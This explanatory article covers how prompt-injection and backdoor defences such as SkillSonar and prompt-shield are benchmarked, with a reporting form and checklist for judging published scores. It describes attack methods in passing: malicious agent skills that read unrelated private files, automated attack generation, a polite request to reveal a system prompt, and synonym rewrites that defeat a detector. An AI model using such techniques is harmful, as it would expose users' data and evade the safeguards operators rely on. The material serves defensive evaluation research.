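### Why developers still need their own tests

Often no public test fits the system. The payment guard compares transfers with a list that one company's users approved, and no outside benchmark contains that list. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework, AI 200-2, that gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of relying on generic tests.

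A public benchmark can also run without exercising the defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested prompt-shield, an open-source set of prompt-injection detectors. One detector looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document and ignores inputs shorter than 100 tokens, which contain too little text to compare. Most samples in the five public collections were shorter than that, so switching the detector on changed none of the scores. Munirathinam had to create longer documents to test it.

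### SkillSonar on its own benchmark and on others

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, tested a guard, SkillSonar, on attacks they generated themselves and on two outside benchmarks. The guard protects agents that load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. A malicious skill might help an agent summarise a project's files but also include an instruction to read unrelated private ones. SkillSonar is itself a skill, with a written policy that requires the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's task, then allow the action, find a safer alternative or ask the user.

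Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, SCOPE-R, by having one language-model agent edit a harmless skill to make it malicious. A second agent carried out an ordinary task with the skill, and a third judged whether the attack had worked. If it had not, the first agent tried again with feedback, up to a fixed number of rounds. The team kept only the 206 attacks that the judge counted as successful. They used 95 to improve the guard through automated edits and tested it on the other 111. Of those 111, 52 came from the same four families as the training attacks, and 59 came from two families left out of training.

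Every attack in SCOPE-R had supposedly worked once. But when Yang and colleagues ran the test attacks on an unguarded agent built on the model GLM-5, only 48% succeeded in the familiar families and 61% in the unseen ones. Some attacks had probably succeeded by chance the first time, and the judge had wrongly counted some failures as successes. When people checked a sample of its reported successes, they confirmed 88%. Saying that "only 10% of confirmed attacks got through" would therefore credit SkillSonar with stopping many attacks that would have failed anyway. Yang and colleagues avoid this by reporting the success rate without a guard.

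The table compares results on SCOPE-R and SkillSafetyBench, an outside benchmark that hides attacks in a skill's materials. For the adaptive test, the team ran its attack generator again, this time against the finished guard. The last column uses odds, the number of successes per failure.

| Test | ASR without guard | ASR with SkillSonar | Fall in percentage points | Share of successes prevented | Factor by which the odds fell |
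|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-R, familiar families | 48.2% | 10.4% | 37.8 | 78% | 8 |
| SCOPE-R, unseen families | 60.6% | 11.5% | 49.1 | 81% | 12 |
| New attacks adapted to the guard | 45.1% | 22.9% | 22.2 | 49% | 3 |
| SkillSafetyBench | 93.3% | 52.9% | 40.4 | 43% | 12 |

More than half of the SkillSafetyBench attacks got past the guard, compared with about a tenth of those in SCOPE-R, but the outside attacks were also much stronger to begin with. Whether SkillSonar did worse after allowing for this depends on the measure. It lowered the ASR by about 40 percentage points on SkillSafetyBench, much as it did on SCOPE-R. However, the share of otherwise successful attacks that it prevented was only about half as large as on SCOPE-R. The odds of an attack succeeding fell as much as they did for SCOPE-R's unseen families, and statisticians often prefer odds because percentages have little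 room to move near 0 or 100. We therefore cannot use these figures to separate the effect of authorship from the effect of difficulty.

The adaptive test is clearer evidence, because SkillSonar did worse on it by all three measures than on the fixed SCOPE-R attacks. SkillSonar also has a large weakness that the average doesn't show, in the family of attacks where a skill's stated purpose differs from what it does. It cut the ASR in that family from 41.2% to 5.9% on fixed attacks, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% on adapted ones.

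One rival defence is a permission setting in Claude Code, one of the two agent systems in the study. It asks the user before risky actions. Yang and colleagues tested a version that exempted commands SCOPE-R often needs, such as running Python. This version made almost no difference on SCOPE-R, but it reduced the ASR on SkillSafetyBench from 93.3% to 64.3%. It should not have improved so much if the outside attacks were just harder versions of SCOPE-R's. SkillSonar still came first on SkillSafetyBench, but it led this version by 11 points, compared with 36 or more on SCOPE-R. The strict version, without exemptions, had beaten SkillSonar on SCOPE-R's unseen families with an ASR of 7.3%. It kept timing out on SkillSafetyBench, so the outside comparison lacks one of SkillSonar's strongest rivals.

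On the second outside benchmark, the safety tasks of WildClawBench, SkillSonar raised the safety score from 38% to 54%, the best of the methods tested. Yang and colleagues describe both benchmarks as independently developed, but the name Jing Shao appears in the author lists of both SkillSonar and WildClawBench. That overlap makes SkillSafetyBench the better evidence of the two, though it doesn't suggest that anyone skewed the result.

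SkillSonar works well only if the user tells the agent in the prompt to consult it first. Without that instruction, the ASR on SCOPE-R was 40.0% for familiar families and 58.2% for unseen ones, so someone who merely installed the guard would get little protection. How much the guard hurts performance on the user's real task also varies between models. With GPT-5.4, it reduced the ASR on familiar families from 58.8% to 1.9%, but the agent's task score fell from 0.731 to 0.533.

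### prompt-shield on its own documents and on public collections

Munirathinam's own test set contains 80 business documents generated from templates, 30 of which contain an attack. A basic set of 26 detectors, which look for suspicious text patterns, caught 24 of the 30. Adding either the style detector or a second new detector raised the count to 30, with no false alarms on the 50 clean documents. The second detector uses a method for comparing DNA sequences to recognise known attack phrases even when the attacker has replaced some words with synonyms.

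| Test set | Author | Caught by pattern rules alone | Caught with both new detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of business documents | Munirathinam | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| deepset | Others | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| AgentDojo texts | Others | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | Others | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Second set of business documents | Munirathinam | Not reported | 22 of 30 |

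The pattern rules caught 80% of the attacks in Munirathinam's first set and between 2% and 98% in other people's collections. LLMail-Inject consists mostly of blunt orders to override earlier instructions, which the rules target, while deepset consists mostly of paraphrases. So a test set written by someone else is not necessarily hard. The synonym detector caught an extra 6 of 30 attacks in Munirathinam's set and an extra 13 of 60 in deepset, so its gain of roughly 20 percentage points carried over. However, it also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on a public set of 339 harmless prompts containing attack-like words.

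The style detector did much worse on new material. Munirathinam acknowledges writing the first set knowing what both new detectors measure. Its attacks were commands in capital letters in the middle of calm business prose, a very abrupt change of style. Munirathinam later generated 50 more documents and hid attacks in 30 of them, this time in the same polite tone as the surrounding text. One was a request for the assistant to display its system prompt so that an auditor could check it. The style detector caught none of the 30 attacks and flagged two of the 20 clean documents.

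Munirathinam contrasts this with a perfect score for the style detector "in isolation" on the first set. But in the results table, the style detector achieved that score together with the pattern rules, which caught 24 of the 30 attacks on their own. A closer comparison is the score of the rules with both new detectors, which fell from 30 of 30 on the first set to 22 of 30 on the second. Munirathinam was responsible for both sets, so a change of author cannot explain the drop. Unlike the first set's attacks, the second set's lacked the feature that the detector looks for. Developers can therefore learn a lot from a self-written test if they deliberately leave out the signs that their defence relies on.

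Munirathinam also ran the pattern rules, with the new detectors switched off, on 8,276 attacks from three other research projects. The rules caught 63.0%. Munirathinam explains that the style detector would have ignored most of the short texts and that the synonym detector targets other kinds of phrasing, so neither would have helped much. That is plausible, but the new detectors still have no score on these attacks. Someone who saw the 63.0% beside the perfect score could easily think both numbers described the same system.

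In a small adaptive test, Munirathinam rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms missing from the detector's public word list. The detector caught 19 of the original attacks and none of the rewritten ones. The paper calls this a 95-point "ASR reduction", although the detection rate fell and the attack success rate (ASR) rose. The raw counts prevent a misunderstanding here, and they also clarify the abstract's headline result, a rise in F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 on deepset, which means that prompt-shield went from catching 1 of 60 attacks to catching 14.

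### How researchers report backdoor defences

Readers can do this kind of checking only if the paper contains the necessary numbers. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers, for instance with a small pattern in an image. About 80% of the papers came with source code. But the papers almost never tested defences against an attacker who knew how they worked, or reported running time or memory use.

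More than 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K, which is larger and harder. These are standard public datasets, so the problem here is that developers can choose easy tests even when they don't write them. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on a sample of the defences (16 according to the abstract, 15 according to the introduction) and found that performance on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones.

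The lack of adaptive tests is striking because researchers studying adversarial images had the same problem and had largely changed their practice by 2020. Reporting habits can improve within a few years, but the improvements do not automatically spread to neighbouring fields.

### Degrees of independence

"Independently tested" can describe very different arrangements, so a reader should ask who wrote the attacks, who ran them, who judged whether they succeeded, and who could have withheld the result.

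| Test | Wrote the attacks | Ran them | Judged success | Could withhold the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveSecHarness on its own fixtures | Its developers | Its developers | Its developers | Its developers |
| prompt-shield on attacks from three other projects | Mostly other researchers | Munirathinam | Munirathinam | Munirathinam |
| Progent, as tested by Narisetty and colleagues | An outside team | An outside team | AgentDojo's checks | An outside team |

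Running someone else's attacks improves only the first of these. The power to withhold a result is the easiest to overlook, because readers don't know that an unpublished test was run. If ten developers try the same outside benchmark and only the four with good scores publish, those scores may all be accurate but together overstate how well such defences work. Announcing a test before running it helps, as does letting the outside tester publish whatever it finds.

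The same questions apply when large AI companies publish prompt-injection results for their own models. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, included the high attack success rate after a hundred attempts as well as the low one after a single attempt. Including both makes the results much more useful, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's willingness to publish the worse figure.

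An outside tester can also have a stake in the result. A good result for Progent helps Narisetty and colleagues' company because of the tools the company builds. They were right to disclose this connection, but it is no reason to dismiss their work.

### Hidden test sets run by third parties

A third party could separate these roles by keeping the test data and running the test. NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside experts contribute datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores them and keeps the data out of training. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, not attacks or defences. The same arrangement could work for guards, with outside security researchers contributing the attacks.

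Participation in NIST's programme is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor score can stay away. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets. A hidden test set can also leak through repeated submissions, as in the leaderboard attack that Blum and Hardt described. A hidden set is still fixed, so it cannot replace an adaptive test.

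Private companies also build hidden tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, and tested about 30 models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the company withheld the data because models overfit to widely distributed tests. As far as the article describes, Scale did not develop the models it tested. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the company.

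### A reporting form

Readers can spot most of the problems above if developers answer a fixed set of questions beside every score. The table lists one such set, with answers for the invented team whose guard went from blocking 190 calls to blocking 200.

| Entry | What to state | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of result | Whether each score is a conformance, held-out or adaptive result | First run: its own cases before repairs. Second run: conformance |
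| Authorship | Who wrote, ran and judged the attacks, and who could withhold the result | The team did all of it |
| Freeze date and changes | When the defence last changed before the test, and what changed afterwards | It added rules for ten misses after the first run |
| Data overlap | Templates, sources or authors shared with the development data | It repaired the guard using the test set |
| Threat model and budget | What the attacker knows and learns, and how many attempts are allowed | Fixed calls, one attempt each, no adaptation |
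| Raw counts | Results with and without the defence, and the number of separate templates | 190 of 200, then 200 of 200, from 20 templates |
| Harmless use | The FPR with its denominator, and the share of ordinary tasks completed | 0 of 100 calls blocked, task completion not measured |
| Versions and settings | The versions of the defence, model and judge, and any special instructions | A different guard version for each score |
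| Known failures | What still gets through, and what nobody tested | Sharing a calendar with a stranger, not tested |
| Interests | Who paid for the test and who benefits from a good score | The team built the guard |

Several entries take only a few words but prevent serious misreadings. A buyer would learn from "Versions and settings" that SkillSonar needs an instruction in the prompt. "Raw counts" includes the result without the defence because SkillSonar's 10.4% means something different when unguarded agents resist half of the attacks. Readers can use the number of templates to allow for similar variants. A confidence interval belongs in this entry only if the attacks are sampled from a population the team can name.

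Official guidance covers part of this form. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of its AI 800-2 guide, with comments open until 31 March 2026. A response from Princeton University quotes the draft's statement that it concentrates on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The draft's first two practices are to define an evaluation's objectives and to choose benchmarks that meet them. For a defence, this corresponds to stating the threat model and the type of result before picking the attacks.

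An attacker can study a defence and try again, but a capability test normally has no such opponent. A report on a defence therefore also needs to state what the attacker knew, how many attempts were made and what was repaired after each run, even if its developers follow general benchmarking guidance closely. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover safeguard testing, red-teaming, building one's own evaluations or interpreting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a later draft on how much AI adds to what people can do.

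A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, helps with the first entry on the form. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy over a wider population of similar ones, and notes that the two require different calculations. The team's 200 of 200 is accuracy on a fixed set, but "blocks 100% of attacks" is a claim about the wider population. AI 800-3 also promotes a family of statistical models that can estimate both the difficulty of test items and the ability of the systems tested. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. If developers published results for each attack, and several defences had faced both sets of attacks, similar models could help to separate the effect of who wrote the attacks from the effect of how difficult they are in cases like SkillSonar's.

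### Rewriting "blocks 100% of attacks"

With the form filled in, the team can replace its claim with a paragraph like this:

> The developers wrote 200 attack calls, ten variants for each of 20 harmful actions. On the first run, the guard blocked 190. All ten misses were variants of one action, emptying a folder by synchronising it with an empty one. The developers then added rules for these misses, and the current version blocks all 200 calls, which now serve as a regression suite. It blocked none of 100 harmless calls. Nobody has yet tested the guard on attacks written by other people or against attackers who adapt to it. The tests also did not cover calendar sharing or measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with the guard in place.

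If there is room for only one sentence, the team could write, "Before repairs, the guard blocked 190 of 200 attack calls written by its own developers." This is longer than the original claim, but it includes the first score, the number of calls and who wrote them. The team can mention the 200 of 200 score elsewhere as evidence that the repairs work on the cases that prompted them.

For an enforced invariant, the team should instead state the rule, the routes it covers and the components it relies on, and present the 200 calls as conformance checks.

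### Questions for judging a published score

A reader with limited time can ask these questions in order. The early ones are quick to answer, and a bad answer to any of them may make the rest unnecessary.

1. Did the developers change the defence after seeing how it did on these attacks? If so, look for the score from before the changes. Without it, the published score shows only conformance.
2. How many of the same attacks succeed without the defence? If hardly any do, the test cannot show that the defence helps.
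3. What does the defence cost in blocked requests and unfinished tasks? A missing answer is a bad sign.
4. Who wrote the attacks, and do they contain the particular sign that the defence looks for? The style detector in prompt-shield had a perfect score on shouted commands and caught no polite ones.
5. Has anyone attacked this version of the defence while knowing how it works, and how many attempts did they have?
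6. Who could have kept a bad result secret?

Authorship comes fourth because knowing who wrote a test helps little until the reader knows whether the developers used it to repair the defence and whether the attacks work at all.

### The costs of disclosure

Most entries in the ten-part form take little work if the team keeps a log from the beginning, so small teams can complete them as well as large companies. Munirathinam, working as an independent researcher, published counts, scripts, known weaknesses and two small adaptive tests. The main experiments take about four minutes to run, and the test that defeated the synonym detector takes less than a second.

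Large repeated tests can be expensive. Yang and colleagues repeated their main experiment ten times with GLM-5, but ran the other two models only once because of the cost. A small team that cannot afford an adaptive test can write "not done", which is far more useful than leaving the entry out.

The commercial disadvantage is harder to avoid. A team that reports 190 of 200 will look worse than a rival that reports 100%, even if the rival's guard is weaker and its developers repaired it until it passed. Individual teams can do little about this, but buyers can require every seller to report scores in the same form, and conferences could require the same of papers.

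Publishing the attacks themselves carries a different risk, because someone may use them against systems that still have the weakness. Yang and colleagues plan to release the task sources, attack categories, success criteria and evaluation scripts for SCOPE-R, but remove or restrict the most dangerous attack details. Outsiders could then check the method but not every attack. Munirathinam released everything, including the 20 rewritten attacks. The synonym list these attacks exploit was already public, so a capable attacker could have produced similar ones without help, and publishing them probably added little risk.

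Publishing a test set also spoils it for later testing, and future models may train on it. A sensible compromise is to publish old attacks once the affected systems are fixed, and to describe newer ones only by category, count and the rule for judging success. The team can give the full set to an outside tester under an agreement that lets the tester publish the score. Buyers can learn a great deal from a figure such as "ten of 200" with almost no benefit to attackers, so keeping a particular attack secret does not justify withholding the number that got through.
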